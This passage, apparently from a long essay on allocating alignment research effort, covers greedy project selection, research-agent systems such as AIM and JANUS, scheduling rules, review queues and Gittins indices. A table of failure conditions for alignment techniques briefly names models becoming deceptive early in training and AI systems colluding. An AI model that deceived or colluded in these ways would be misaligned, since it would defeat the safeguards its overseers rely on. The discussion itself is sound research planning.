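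Better guarantees take more calculation. For coverage problems with a budget, like the one with the discs, Khuller, Moss and Naor (1999) proved that the greedy rule with the single-project check achieves at least 31.6 per cent of the best possible total. Their second method, described in *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020), tries many small starting sets, completes each one greedily and keeps the best. This restores the 63 per cent guarantee, which Sviridenko (2004) extended to every submodular function in which extra projects never reduce the total. Sviridenko's version tries every starting set of three, but *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy* (2021) shows that pairs are enough for the same guarantee. For a queue of 40 proposals, using pairs cuts the number of starting sets from 9,880 to 780.

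Carrying on past a project that doesn't fit matters here too, because Baliga and colleagues show that stopping there lowers the guarantee to 0.358. With little extra work, a team can raise the guarantee to one half by checking, after each step, whether adding any one project would produce a better final set. If no project needs more than a tenth of the budget, the greedy rule alone gets at least 59 per cent. These figures are minimums for the worst possible queue, and most queues should do much better.

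### Prerequisites and bundles

Some projects are worth more together than apart. Suppose a dataset takes 10 reviewer hours and is worth 5 points alone. A study that uses the dataset takes another 10 hours and is worth nothing without it, but the two together are worth 60 points. The greedy rule scores them separately, at 0.5 and 0 points per hour, so it would rank them below almost any other project.

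The guarantees fail for complements like these, because the study adds more value to a larger set of projects than to a smaller one. Dutta and colleagues measure this effect with the submodularity ratio, which compares the value projects add individually with the value they add together. In this example the ratio is at most 5/60, which lowers the guarantee for projects of equal size from 63 per cent to 8 per cent. If the dataset were worth nothing by itself, there would be no guarantee.

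The remedy is to score the dataset and the study as one proposal. Together they are worth 60 points for 20 hours, or 3 per hour, and can be ranked against the rest of the queue at that rate. Once the dataset exists, the study should be ranked again without the hours already spent on it, at 55 points for 10 hours, or 5.5 per hour.

Scoring projects as a bundle matters most when several share a prerequisite. Suppose three studies each take 5 hours, are each worth 20 points, and all need the same 10-hour dataset, which has no other use. If all 10 hours are counted against each study, each one scores 20 points for 15 hours, or about 1.3 per hour. A team whose other projects produce 2 points per hour would reject all three. Together, the dataset and the three studies are worth 60 points for 25 hours, or 2.4 per hour, so the bundle should go ahead.

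A bundle can also hide a weak project behind strong ones, so the team should remove each project in turn and check that the value lost justifies the hours it would take. The number of possible bundles grows quickly with the number of proposals, but few proposals depend on one another, and the team only has to list those that do. If the team uses a solver, it can keep the projects separate and add a condition that the study can be selected only if the dataset is too.

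### Adding results up or keeping the best one

The values of several studies add up if each informs a different decision, but not if they all seek a solution to the same problem and the team will use only the best one. For example, if a team tries five training methods to fix the same failure and deploys one, the other four add little beyond what the team learns from them.

The choice between these objectives can reverse a ranking. Suppose a team can run five projects. Each safe project always produces 40 points, and each long shot has an independent 10 per cent chance of producing 200 points and otherwise produces nothing.

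| Projects | Expected sum | Expected best result |
|---|---|---|
| Five safe | 200 | 40 |
| One safe, four long shots | 120 | 95 |
| Five long shots | 100 | 82 |

If the total value is the sum of the projects' results, the team should run only safe projects. If only the best result counts, a second safe project adds nothing, but each long shot might beat what the team already has. One safe project is still worth including as a fallback. *Hitting the High Notes* (2020) uses the fact that the expected best result is submodular, so the greedy guarantees apply here too.

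High-variance projects help a search only if the team can tell which result is best. The optimizer's curse applies to noisy results as well as to proposals, because the one that looks best has probably been overestimated. A team that runs long shots should therefore reserve some of its budget for retesting the winner.

### Research agents that search for one result

AIM and JANUS, two systems published in autumn 2026, turn this second objective into explicit rules for AI research agents. Yu and colleagues also judge their planning agent by its best result.

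*AIM* (Agentic Idea Manager; Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as maximising the best score among the ideas tested, within a limit on the total cost of testing. The system clusters ideas by broad research direction. It then ranks the clusters, and the untested ideas in each, by past scores, novelty, how little evidence there is so far, and lessons from earlier attempts. For each parallel branch of work, it decides whether to exploit a highly ranked cluster or explore a neglected one, then makes the same choice among the ideas in that cluster. Every branch gets the same number of experiments, so ranking ideas by promise is the same as ranking them by promise per experiment.

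One round of a data-selection task shows why both moves are useful. Two branches worked in the top-ranked cluster. The branch with the highest-ranked idea scored 0.119, and the branch with an idea ranked fifth of six scored 0.377, which tied the best result so far.

AIM also has an auditor that checks whether the code implements the idea it is supposed to test. If the code doesn't, but the result is otherwise valid, the system rewrites the description of the idea to match the code, so that the score doesn't count for or against the wrong direction.

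Choi and colleagues tested AIM three times on each of ten tasks, using Gemini 3.1 Pro for every system. Five tasks involved speeding up ordinary programs, with up to 300 experiments in six hours. The other five involved training models or writing GPU code, with up to 60 experiments in 12 or 24 hours. AIM averaged 67.0 on the first group and 55.8 on the second, while the strongest competitor, ScientistOne, averaged 65.4 and 50.9. About two-thirds of the gain on the second group came from the data-selection task.

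Choi and colleagues also removed AIM's parts one at a time on the task of speeding up attention, a core calculation in language models. The full system scored 90.5. The score fell by 4.6 points without the clusters and rankings, by 2.9 without the auditor, by 2.4 when a fixed schedule replaced the flexible one, and by 1.3 without the explicit choice between exploring and exploiting. Organising the ideas seems to have mattered more than the exact rule for picking among them, although this evidence comes from a single task.

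JANUS works more like a marginal-value calculation. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, define the reward for each step as the improvement in the best result so far. Before running anything, a language model compares proposals in pairs on three criteria:

- Value improvement is the expected rise in the best result. If the best score so far is 60, a proposal certain to score 55 gets zero, while one with a 10 per cent chance of 90 gets 3.
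- Information gain is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which proposal to pursue next.
- Exploration utility is the expected value of the follow-up projects that a proposal would open up within the remaining budget.

JANUS converts the comparisons into scores v, g and u between 0 and 1, and ranks each proposal by

(v + βg + γu) / (1 + β + γ).

The weights β and γ change with recent progress and the remaining budget. In one long run, the system explored more at the start and whenever progress stalled, and exploited more as the budget ran out. The formula doesn't divide by cost, so a team whose projects vary widely in size would have to add that step.

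Liu and colleagues tested JANUS on 30 machine learning research tasks, with one A100 chip and five hours for each. When every system used the same DeepSeek model, JANUS scored 41.1 out of 100, OpenAI's Codex 38.9 and a system called Arbor 37.3. JANUS beat every human baseline on 13 of the 30 tasks, and Codex did so on 11. Giving JANUS a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised its score to 46.9. The stronger model therefore added 5.8 points, compared with the 2.2 points that the better selection method had added over Codex.

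On three further research problems, versions that only exploited or only explored did worse than the full system. To reach the same scores as JANUS, Codex needed on average 1.5 to 7.5 times as many experiments, depending on the problem. That difference would save a lot of compute for a team short of GPU-hours. But every task in both studies had an automatic score, as in *TasteVal*.

### Spreading work across the ways alignment could fail

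An alignment team may also want several safeguards, so that one still works when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail 10 per cent of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if the failures are independent, but 10 per cent of the time if they always coincide.

Dung and Mai checked seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make them fail. The table gives their judgements for four of the techniques. RLHF trains a model on human ratings of its answers. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a judge. Representation engineering finds and changes a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

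| Condition | RLHF | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept much cost for safety | Holds | Unclear | Holds | May fail |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | Holds | Unclear |
| Models become deceptive early in training | May fail | Holds | May fail | Holds |
| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | Holds | Unclear |
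| Narrow training causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Checking work is no easier than doing it | May fail | May fail | Holds | Holds |
| Alignment training generalises dangerously | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |

Counting the new conditions a project covers gives a rough estimate of its marginal value. For a team that already works on representation engineering, RLHF covers no new condition, debate covers early deception, and Scientist AI covers both early deception and dangerous generalisation. But conditions can occur together. If models become deceptive early and developers also refuse to pay for a safer design, representation engineering and Scientist AI may both fail.

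Dung and Mai describe their analysis as highly exploratory, and a table of yes-or-no judgements can't show how likely each failure condition is. The table is still more useful than sorting projects by topic, because RLHF, training on AI feedback and using weak models to supervise stronger ones share almost all their failure conditions, even though they look like three separate research areas.

They also argue that a team should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the existing one. Suppose the existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time. If a new safeguard fails 5 per cent of the time, but only when the existing one also fails, both will fail 5 per cent of the time. If the new one instead fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the existing one, both will fail only 2 per cent of the time.

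A research organisation that is indifferent to risk still has a reason to spread its work, so the usual comparison with a financial portfolio is misleading here. An investor who splits money between two shares gets the average of their expected returns, however correlated they are, and spreading the money only makes the return steadier. With two attempts at one problem, the expected value itself depends on the correlation. It is 30 points if the attempts succeed or fail together and 51 if they are independent. Independence also makes the outcome slightly more variable, raising the standard deviation from 46 points to 50.

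### Paying for a pilot first

Staged funding lets a team decide whether to continue a project after seeing an early result. A project can therefore be worth starting even when funding all of it at once would be a mistake.

Suppose a study needs 40 reviewer hours and has a 30 per cent chance of being worth 200 points. Its expected value is 60 points, or 1.5 per hour. If other projects produce 2 points per hour, the team should reject it. But a 5-hour pilot would come out positive 80 per cent of the time if the idea works and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't.

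The chance of a positive pilot is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 38 per cent. After a positive pilot, the chance that the idea works rises to 0.24/0.38, or 63 per cent, and the full study is worth 126 points for its 40 hours. After a negative pilot, the full study is worth only 19 points, so the team stops.

| Plan | Expected value | Expected reviewer hours | Value per hour | Net value after charging 2 points per hour |
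|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full study at once | 60 | 40 | 1.5 | −20 |
| Pilot first | 48 | 20.2 | 2.4 | 7.6 |

The pilot lowers expected value by 12 points because it sometimes rules out an idea that would have worked, but it saves almost half the hours. This moves the project from below the cut-off to above it.

A pilot is worth nothing if its result can't change the decision. If other projects produced only 0.4 points per hour, the full study would be worth running even after a negative pilot, so the team should skip the pilot. The information-gain criterion in JANUS is similar because it measures only uncertainty about what to do next. Before the pilot begins, the team should write down the result that would make it stop, since people who have just spent weeks on a project tend to find reasons to continue.

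Staging also helps with overlapping projects. If the two 30 per cent attempts each need 10 hours, running the second only when the first fails keeps the full 51 points and cuts the expected time from 20 hours to 17. The drawback is a delay whenever the first attempt fails. Gittins indices, a method for ranking projects whose value becomes clearer as they run, extend this reasoning to many stages.

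### When to concentrate

Spreading work across directions makes sense if the first hours on each are the most productive. Often they aren't, because a team has to build tools and learn a method before it can make progress. Suppose a team has 40 hours and two independent directions, and spending all 40 hours on one gives a 40 per cent chance of success. If 20 hours on a direction give a 30 per cent chance, splitting the time is better, because the chance that at least one direction succeeds is 51 per cent. If 20 hours give only a 10 per cent chance, that figure falls to 19 per cent and concentrating is better.

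Concentrating on one approach also makes sense when most of the gain comes from refining it. On the data-selection task, AIM scored 61.8, while AdaEvolve, a system that keeps improving its best program, scored 82.7. Choi and colleagues suspect that small adjustments to a single recipe mattered more on this task than finding a different strategy.

If only one direction in 20 is good enough and nobody can tell in advance which, their theory implies that testing 14 distinct directions is enough for an even chance of finding a good one, and 46 for a 90 per cent chance. If half the directions are good enough, four or five tests are enough for 90 per cent. The calculation assumes that a single test reveals whether a direction is good, which is optimistic for research that needs months of refinement. A team that can make only three serious attempts and faces one good direction in 20 would probably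 gain more from improving its judgement than from dividing its effort among more directions.

An organisation also has to consider what other groups are doing. If five groups are already making independent attempts at a problem, each with a 30 per cent chance of success, a sixth such attempt raises the chance that at least one succeeds by only about 5 percentage points, compared with 30 for the first. A small team can therefore put all its effort into one neglected direction and still make the field more diverse. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, similarly argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that working with a model's internals has different strengths and weaknesses from other machine learning methods, so specialists in it widen the range of what the field can do.

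## Deciding what runs first

After choosing a set of projects, the team still has to order them, because some lose value while they wait. For example, a replication worth 100 points may be worth nearly as much next year, while a 20-point check on a model that a lab is about to release may be worth nothing in a month. The check should therefore run first, even though the replication is the stronger choice for the set.

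Ordering therefore depends on each project's cost of delay, which is the value it loses for each week its result is late.

### Smith's rule

Suppose projects X and Y both need the same senior researcher full time. X takes three weeks and loses 6 points for every week until it finishes. Y takes one week and loses 5 points a week. If Y goes first, it loses 5 points, and X finishes after four weeks and loses 24, for a total of 29. If X goes first, it loses 18 points and Y loses 20, for a total of 38.

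X has the higher cost of delay, but running it first makes Y wait three weeks, which loses 15 points. Running Y first makes X wait only one week, which loses 6 points, 9 fewer.

The same comparison works for any two neighbours in a schedule. Let w be a project's cost of delay per week and p the weeks it takes. If project k runs just before project j, swapping them saves wⱼpₖ and costs wₖpⱼ. The swap is worthwhile when

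wⱼ/pⱼ > wₖ/pₖ.

Swapping two neighbouring projects doesn't change when any other project finishes. Any order that isn't sorted by this ratio has at least one neighbouring pair that the team should swap, so the best order runs from the highest ratio to the lowest. W. E. Smith published this rule in 1956, and the lecture notes *Reductions among Scheduling Problems; Single Machine Environments* (2009) give the same proof.

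When reviewer hours are scarce, p is the time a project occupies the reviewers. Suppose the team has chosen B, C and E from the earlier examples and has 20 reviewer hours a week. The costs of delay below are hypothetical.

| Project | Value | Reviewer hours | Points lost per week | Points lost per week, per reviewer hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: monitor benchmark | 36 | 12 | 1.5 | 0.125 |
| B: red-teaming sweep | 40 | 40 | 2.0 | 0.050 |
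| C: interpretability replication | 30 | 15 | 0.2 | 0.013 |

The best order is E, B, C, which loses about 6.8 points to delay. Ranking by value per reviewer hour would give E, C, B and lose about 7.9. The two rankings agree when every project loses the same fraction of its value each week, because weekly loss is then proportional to value. A team that can't estimate urgency can therefore reasonably default to the value-per-hour ranking it used to select projects.

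In *Deterministic Machine Scheduling Problems*, Lawler, Lenstra and colleagues list the usual assumptions for such problems: all the projects are ready at the start, none has a deadline or depends on another, and the team knows how long each will take. They also assume that nobody interrupts a project, but note that interruptions bring no advantage when everything is ready at the start. For example, if the researcher split each week equally between X and Y, Y would finish after two weeks and X after four, for a loss of 34 points instead of 29.

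Simple prerequisites need only a small change, which is to rank a prerequisite and the work that depends on it as one block. Suppose a dataset takes two weeks and has no value alone, and a study that needs it takes one more week and loses 9 points a week. Ranked separately, the dataset would come last and hold up the study. As a block, the two lose 9 points a week and take three weeks, for a ratio of 3, which puts them after Y (5) and before X (2). That order loses 83 points, compared with 92 if X runs before the block.

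Deadlines make ordering harder, because the order then affects which projects are worth running. If several projects lose all their value on the same date, choosing which ones to finish in time is the knapsack problem again. If the deadlines differ but every project would lose the same value by being late, a method from the 1960s finds the best plan. The team adds projects in order of deadline, and whenever one would finish late, it drops the longest project scheduled so far.

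### The same rule in queues and product development

Research proposals keep arriving, so the team rarely has a complete list to sort. Queueing theory has a version of Smith's ratio for this situation, called the cμ rule, where c is the cost of delay and μ (mu) is the number of jobs of a given type that the server could finish per week, or 1 divided by their average length. *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1994) traces the rule from Smith's fixed list of jobs to David Cox and Walter Smith, who appear to have been the first to prove it for jobs that arrive at random.

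Jobs often lose value faster the longer they wait. Van Mieghem replaces c with the rate at which the oldest waiting job of each type is losing value, and proves that this is close to optimal when the server is near capacity. Suppose a replication always loses 3 points a week, while a pre-release check loses 1 point in its first week, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and 4 in its fourth. If both take equally long to review, a new replication should go ahead of a new check, but a check that has waited three weeks should go ahead of any replication. *Minimization of Time-Varying Costs in Single-Machine Scheduling* extends Smith's ratio to some other changing costs, including discounted ones.

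Product developers call this idea "weighted shortest job first". Scaled Agile's *Weighted Shortest Job First* defines it as relative cost of delay divided by relative job duration, and recommends updating the order continuously. Relative estimates are quick to make, but if a score of 8 doesn't mean twice the cost of delay of a score of 4, they cause the problem described earlier for rating scales. Total duration can also be the wrong denominator. A training run that takes six weeks but needs only two reviewer hours is a very short job for the reviewers, and they should usually approve it early so it can run while they do other work.

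### How long results wait for review

The length of the wait depends mostly on how busy the reviewers are. Little's law, a basic result about queues, states that

average number of unfinished items = items finished per week × average weeks each item takes.

If 30 results are waiting or under review and reviewers finish 5 a week, the average result takes six weeks to get through review. This follows from Little's law, which holds for almost any queue whose long-run averages are stable. The team can shorten that time only by finishing more reviews each week or by having fewer results in the system.

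A simple model shows how the number of unfinished results depends on load, the share of reviewers' time that incoming work would fill. One reviewer checks results in order of arrival. Results arrive at random, and review lengths vary so much that the time already spent on a review doesn't help predict the time left.

Let s be the average review length, W the average wait before a review starts, and ρ (rho) the load. A new result finds some average number of unfinished results ahead of it, and each will take s on average, so W is that number multiplied by s. By Little's law, the number is the arrival rate multiplied by W + s. The arrival rate multiplied by s is the load, so W = ρ(W + s), which gives

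W = s × ρ/(1 − ρ).

| Load | Average wait, in review-lengths | Working hours of waiting if a review takes 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 5 |
| 80% | 4 | 20 |
| 90% | 9 | 45 |
| 95% | 19 | 95 |
| 98% | 49 | 245 |

At 100 per cent load or above, the backlog grows without limit. The load in the last row of the table is a common target in industry. According to Harvard Business Review's *Six Myths of Product Development* (2012), surveys in executive courses found that the average product-development manager keeps more than 98 per cent of capacity in use.

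These waits depend on how much review lengths vary. They would be half as long if every review took the same time, and two and a half times as long if the standard deviation of review lengths were twice the average. Two reviewers sharing one queue would cut the wait at 95 per cent load from 19 times the average review length to about 9 times, even with twice as many results arriving, so a shared queue is better than a separate queue for each reviewer.

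A Harvard Business Review article describes a pharmaceutical company whose animal-testing department had to use its resources efficiently. The department stayed busy, and the scientists looking for new drugs waited three to four months for tests that took little more than a week. The article's remedies include judging such a department by how quickly it responds and adding capacity wherever use reaches 70 per cent.

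### Limiting unfinished projects

When reviewer hours are the scarcest resource, reviewers should be kept busy under the theory of constraints. A research team can keep them almost always busy, with few results waiting, by holding good proposals back and starting one each time a reviewer finishes a project. The recommendation to leave reviewers spare capacity is based on the waiting formula, which assumes that results arrive whether or not a reviewer is free, but a team can control when projects start.

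Suppose one group of agents completes a project, on average, in half the time a reviewer needs to check it. Both times vary at random, as in the waiting model, and the team caps the number of projects that agents have started and reviewers haven't finished checking.

| Cap on unfinished projects | Reviewer busy | Agents busy | Time from start to accepted result, in review-lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
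| 1 | 67% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 86% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 4 | 97% | 48% | 4.1 |
| 8 | 99.8% | 50% | 8.0 |
| 40 | 100% | 50% | 40 |

Raising the cap from 4 to 40 increases output by about 3 per cent and makes each project take almost ten times as long. A cap of 1 is too strict, because the reviewer has nothing to do while the agents work. Even with a cap of 40, the agents are idle half the time. Keeping them fully busy requires removing the cap, which makes the backlog grow without limit.

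A large backlog can also reduce output. Suppose a reviewer has 40 hours a week, each review takes 5 hours, and each unfinished project takes another half hour a week for updates and remembering where it stood. With 10 unfinished projects, the reviewer has 35 hours left and finishes 7 reviews a week. With 40, the reviewer has 20 hours left and finishes 4. By Little's law, the average project takes ten weeks instead of about a week and a half.

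Late review also lets errors spread. If agents start one follow-up a week on a result that turns out to be wrong, a ten-week delay produces ten worthless follow-ups, and the reviewers may have to read those too. Harvard Business Review warns that queues keep developers on unproductive paths for longer. It also reports that one branch of the military found that cost and schedule overruns rose with the fourth power of a project's duration, so doubling the planned length multiplied them by 16. Long projects are often harder in other ways, though, so this doesn't prove that length caused the overruns.

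The article recommends setting a hard limit on active projects, starting new ones only as fast as the team finishes old ones, and staffing each project fully until it is done. For a team that uses AI agents, the limit should count each project from its first experiment to its final check, but not proposals that nobody has started, since these can wait in the research queue with little downside.

Idle agents and GPUs can still do work that shortens reviews, such as repeating an experiment with new random seeds or answering an AI reviewer's comments. If GPU-hours are scarcest, rather than review time, the team should keep enough approved work ready that the GPUs are never idle.

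### Projects that reveal their prospects as they run

Smith's rule requires a duration for each project, but often nobody knows whether an idea will take two weeks or two months until someone tries it. The earlier pilot calculation covered a single decision made under this uncertainty. The Gittins index, which the statistician John Gittins developed in the 1970s, applies to projects with any number of such decisions.

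Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, defines the index as the highest value that a team can get, over all possible stopping rules, for the ratio

expected discounted value before stopping ÷ expected discounted time before stopping.

A stopping rule may use only what the team has learned so far. Discounting multiplies the value and the time in week t by βᵗ, where β (beta) is slightly below 1, so later weeks count for less. The best policy is to work on the project with the highest index, update that project's index as results come in, and switch when another project's index is higher.

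Suppose a speculative project will produce 24 points when it finishes. After one week, the team will know which of two situations it is in. There is a 25 per cent chance that the project needs only one more week, and a 75 per cent chance that it needs seven. A steady project produces 8 points after two weeks, or 4 points a week. Ignoring the small effect of discounting, the speculative project has two sensible stopping rules:

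| Rule for the speculative project | Expected value | Expected weeks | Points per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always finish | 24 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Stop after a bad first week | 6 | 1.25 | 4.8 |

The index is the higher figure, 4.8, so the speculative project should go first, even though it would rank below the steady project if the team had to finish it. If the first week goes well, the index rises to 24 and the team continues. If it goes badly, the index falls to 24/7, or about 3.4, and the team switches to the steady project, though it can return to the speculative one later.

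The gain in this example is tiny. If each project loses 1 per cent of its value per week until it finishes, the index policy loses 2.18 points on average, compared with 2.20 for starting with the steady project. The gain can be much larger when an early result separates very good projects from hopeless ones.

Weber proves that the policy is optimal by imagining that the team pays a fee for each week of work on a project. The fee starts at the most the team would willingly pay, given that it can stop at any time. Whenever the project's prospects get worse and the team would quit, the fee drops just enough to keep the team working. No policy can yield an expected profit after these fees, so a policy's expected value can't exceed its expected fees. A project's fee never rises, so always choosing the project with the highest fee puts the largest fees first and maximizes their discounted total.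 That policy breaks even exactly, so it also maximizes expected value.

The index favours projects the team knows little about. In Weber's example of choosing between two drugs, the one with fewer trials has a lower estimated success rate but a slightly higher index, 0.5163 against 0.5156. Another trial of the less-tested drug is more likely to change what the doctor does next.

Two earlier rules are special cases of the index. For a project with a fixed duration and a single payoff at the end, the index is close to value divided by duration when β is near 1. For a closed box in Weitzman's search problem, it is the reservation price. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) describes the general idea as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one. In the paper's small search example, looking only one step ahead yields 11.3 on average and the index policy yields 11.4,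 but the paper notes that the gap can be arbitrarily large in other cases.

The proof needs several assumptions that research often breaks:

- The team works on one project at a time and can switch at no cost.
- Projects are independent, so progress on one reveals nothing about another.
- A project that nobody is working on doesn't change.
- The discount rate is constant and there is no final deadline.

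An alignment project changes even while idle, because other groups publish and the model it studies becomes obsolete. *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation* (Niño-Mora, 2010) introduces the field that studies such "restless" projects, an extension of the classic model. Scully and Terenin argue that the index often remains a good guide where it isn't optimal, with examples from experiment selection and computer queues. A research team probably doesn't need to calculate the index exactly. The team can estimate what the next few weeks might reveal, choose a stopping rule, and rank the project by expected value per week under that rule.

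### When more people can't save time

Some projects must run in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before. A programme therefore takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, however many people or agents the organisation has.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the main constraint on alignment is work that can't be sped up by adding people. In his toy model, alignment takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that different people do at the same time. The other 100 are four pieces that each take 25 years and can't go any faster. Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four on the long pieces and 36 on the rest, and 4,000 people would take just as long.

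If AI that matches people in all areas were 26 years away in this model, bringing it forward by two years would be fatal, even if doing so completed all 900 years of the parallel work. Soares uses this to argue against research that speeds up AI capabilities while also helping alignment. In his view, observing how current models behave is mostly parallel work, while finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is mostly serial. The evidence is largely historical, such as general relativity and other advances that seem to have needed a few people to spend years rebuilding the basic ideas.

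In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly gives "serial depth" as one reason to start research early. He is less certain of it than of his other reasons, partly because examples from business suggest lead times of a couple of years at most. He also gives a reason to wait, nearsightedness, which is the risk that early research will address the wrong problem or one that later tools would make easy. Early research could plausibly have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same work done later. That estimate assumed 25 to 35 years before most of the risk from AI, and the case for waiting weakens as that time shrinks.

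Readers have raised several objections to Soares's argument. One is that alignment may not need a complete theory. If rough methods work on the next generation of AI systems, those systems could help align the generation after, and the 25-year pieces would never be needed. Another is that some serial work can't begin without capable models to study. Interpretability researchers, for example, learned more from large image models than from small ones. A third is that nobody knows in advance which work is serial, and parallel experiments may be how researchers find out. Soares accepts that many people can usefully work on engineering at once, but thinks alignment hasn't yet reached the stage where anyone could specify the engineering problem.

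The dispute is about whether long chains of dependent steps exist, which the toy model assumes. The objection about rough methods seems the strongest, but it depends on people being able to check the help they get from AI systems. An organisation can plan for serial work without settling the dispute, since some of its own projects clearly have dependent steps.

A project that needs reviewer time spread over many weeks has a latest starting date. If a conceptual study needs two reviewer hours a week for 40 weeks and must inform a decision in a year, it has to start within 12 weeks. Providing all 80 hours in the final month would not work. A ranking by value per reviewer hour doesn't show latest starting dates, so the team has to check them separately.

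Faster agents shorten a chain of dependent steps only if review keeps up. Suppose a project has ten such steps, each taking an agent one day and a reviewer one day. With reviewers at 80 per cent load, each result waits an average of four days for review, and the project takes about 60 working days. At 95 per cent load, it takes about 210. Delaying any step delays the whole project, so the team should assign each step the whole project's cost of delay when applying Smith's rule. If that moves these results to the front of the review queue, each waits only for the current review to finish, and the project takes about 30 days even at 95 per cent load.

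## Changing the queue when the scarce resource changes

Faster agents can move a team's bottleneck from coding to review, and a new cluster or a departing reviewer can move it again. The last of Goldratt's five steps is to start over when the bottleneck moves, which for a research queue means selecting proposals again under the new limits.

Suppose the team with the five proposals still has 77 reviewer hours, but its supply of H200 GPU-hours grows. The table shows each GPU-hour limit at which the best set of whole projects changes. The last column gives the value of the relaxed plan, which can fund projects partially.

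| Thousand GPU-hours | Best set | Value | Reviewer hours used | Value of relaxed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | B, C, E | 106 | 67 | 112.5 |
| 82 | A, C, D | 114 | 73 | 130.9 |
| 90 | A, B, C | 130 | 65 | 138.3 |
| 100 | A, B, E | 136 | 62 | 147.5 |
| 120 | A, B, C, E | 166 | 77 | 166.0 |

Increasing GPU capacity above 120 thousand leaves the total at 166, because the four projects already use every reviewer hour and project D needs another 48.

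This change can't be predicted from the shadow price of compute. In the relaxed plan, that price stays at 12/13 of a point per thousand GPU-hours up to 120 thousand, then drops to zero. Throughout that range, B, C and E are fully funded, and A and D break even. Each extra thousand GPU-hours funds another 1.7 per cent of A, worth 1.007 points, using reviewer time taken from 0.35 per cent of D, worth 0.084 points. The net gain is 12/13 of a point. At 120 thousand, A is fully funded and D has no funding, so no more reviewer time can move from D to A.

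The selected projects can change even when the price does not. At 82 thousand, A and D replace B and E. At 90 thousand, D drops out and B returns. C drops out at 100 thousand and returns at 120 thousand. These changes mostly reflect which projects happen to fit together. A team that received its new chips in small batches and followed the solver's selection each time would start D and abandon it soon afterwards.

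### Projects already under way

The table assumes that nothing has started. Once work has begun, the team should rank each unfinished project by

remaining value ÷ remaining cost,

where both figures look only forward.

Suppose the team is halfway through B, C and E when the extra chips arrive, and each project produces its value only when it finishes. The team has used 30 thousand GPU-hours and 33.5 reviewer hours. If the GPU-hour limit rises to 82 thousand, it has 52 thousand GPU-hours and 43.5 reviewer hours left. Neither A nor D fits any more, so the team should finish B, C and E. These remain the best set until the limit reaches 105 thousand, when replacing E with A gives 130 points. At 110 thousand, replacing C instead gives 136, and at 120 thousand the team can finish all three and also run A.

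E would now yield 36 points for another 15 thousand GPU-hours, or 2.4 points per thousand, compared with 1.2 at the start. The ratio has doubled because the remaining GPU-hours have halved, so favoring E now isn't the sunk cost fallacy.

The same rule can end a project that looks nearly finished. Say C has used 18,000 of its forecast 20,000 GPU-hours when someone finds a bug, and it now needs another 20,000. Early results have also cut its value to 15 points. Its ratio is now 0.75 points per thousand GPU-hours, which is below the shadow price of compute even before counting reviewer hours, so the team should stop. Anyone relying on the old forecast would continue, thinking the project needed only 2,000 more GPU-hours.

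Remaining value should also exclude what the project has already delivered. If B has reported half the failures it will find, and that half is worth 20 points, finishing it adds only the other 20. Its ratio is then the same as when it started.

### A margin before switching

Stopping one project to start another uses up time. Someone has to record where the first one stood, and the reviewer has to learn the second. The team should switch only if

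(new project's value − its fees) − (current project's remaining value − its remaining fees) > fees for the switch,

with fees calculated at shadow prices. Suppose a reviewer hour is worth 2 points. The current project has 20 points left and needs 8 hours, for a surplus of 4. A new one is worth 25 points and needs 9 hours, for a surplus of 7. The new project has the better ratio, 2.8 points per hour against 2.5, but if switching takes 2 hours it costs 4 points to gain 3.

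A team with noisy estimates needs a further margin before it switches projects. If two projects are equally good and the team re-estimates both every week with fresh, independent errors, their order will flip in half the weeks. If each estimate's errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two estimates has a standard deviation of about 28 points. A team that switches only for a lead of at least 28 points would switch in about 16 per cent of weeks. However, when a new project really is 28 points better, the team would take two weeks on average to notice. Averaging new estimates with old ones reduces the noise and allows a smaller margin.

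The new project's estimate also deserves more suspicion than the current project's. The new project looks the best of many in the queue, so the optimizer's curse has probably inflated its estimate, while the current project's estimate is based partly on some results.

Fixed review dates prevent much of the churn in the queue. A team could re-rank once a month and, between reviews, only check whether each new proposal is worth more than the resources it would use, valued at their current shadow prices. The team would need an extra review if a resource limit moved outside the range in which its shadow price holds, or if a project produced the result that was supposed to stop it.

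Re-ranking is quick if the queue records how much of every resource each proposal needs, including resources that are plentiful today. Under the original limits, B ranks first, then C and E, with A and D tied for last. Once the team has more than 120 thousand GPU-hours, only reviewer hours matter, and the order becomes A, E, C, B, D without anyone rereading a proposal. If the queue recorded only GPU-hours, the team would have to ask senior people, whose time had just become scarce, to estimate the reviewer hours.

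### When the team can see a change coming

A team that expects a resource limit to change can compare what a project's resources are worth now with what they would be worth later. Suppose a new cluster has a 60 per cent chance of arriving by next quarter. If it arrives, extra GPU-hours will be worth nothing and a reviewer hour will be worth 1 point, the value per hour of B, the weakest of the four projects the team would then run. If the cluster is late, the present values will hold. The expected value next quarter is therefore 0.37 points per thousand GPU-hours, down from 0.92, and 0.78 points per reviewer hour, up from 0.46.

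Delaying a proposal also loses value. The last column uses the weekly losses from the earlier scheduling example, plus an assumed loss of 1 point a week for A.

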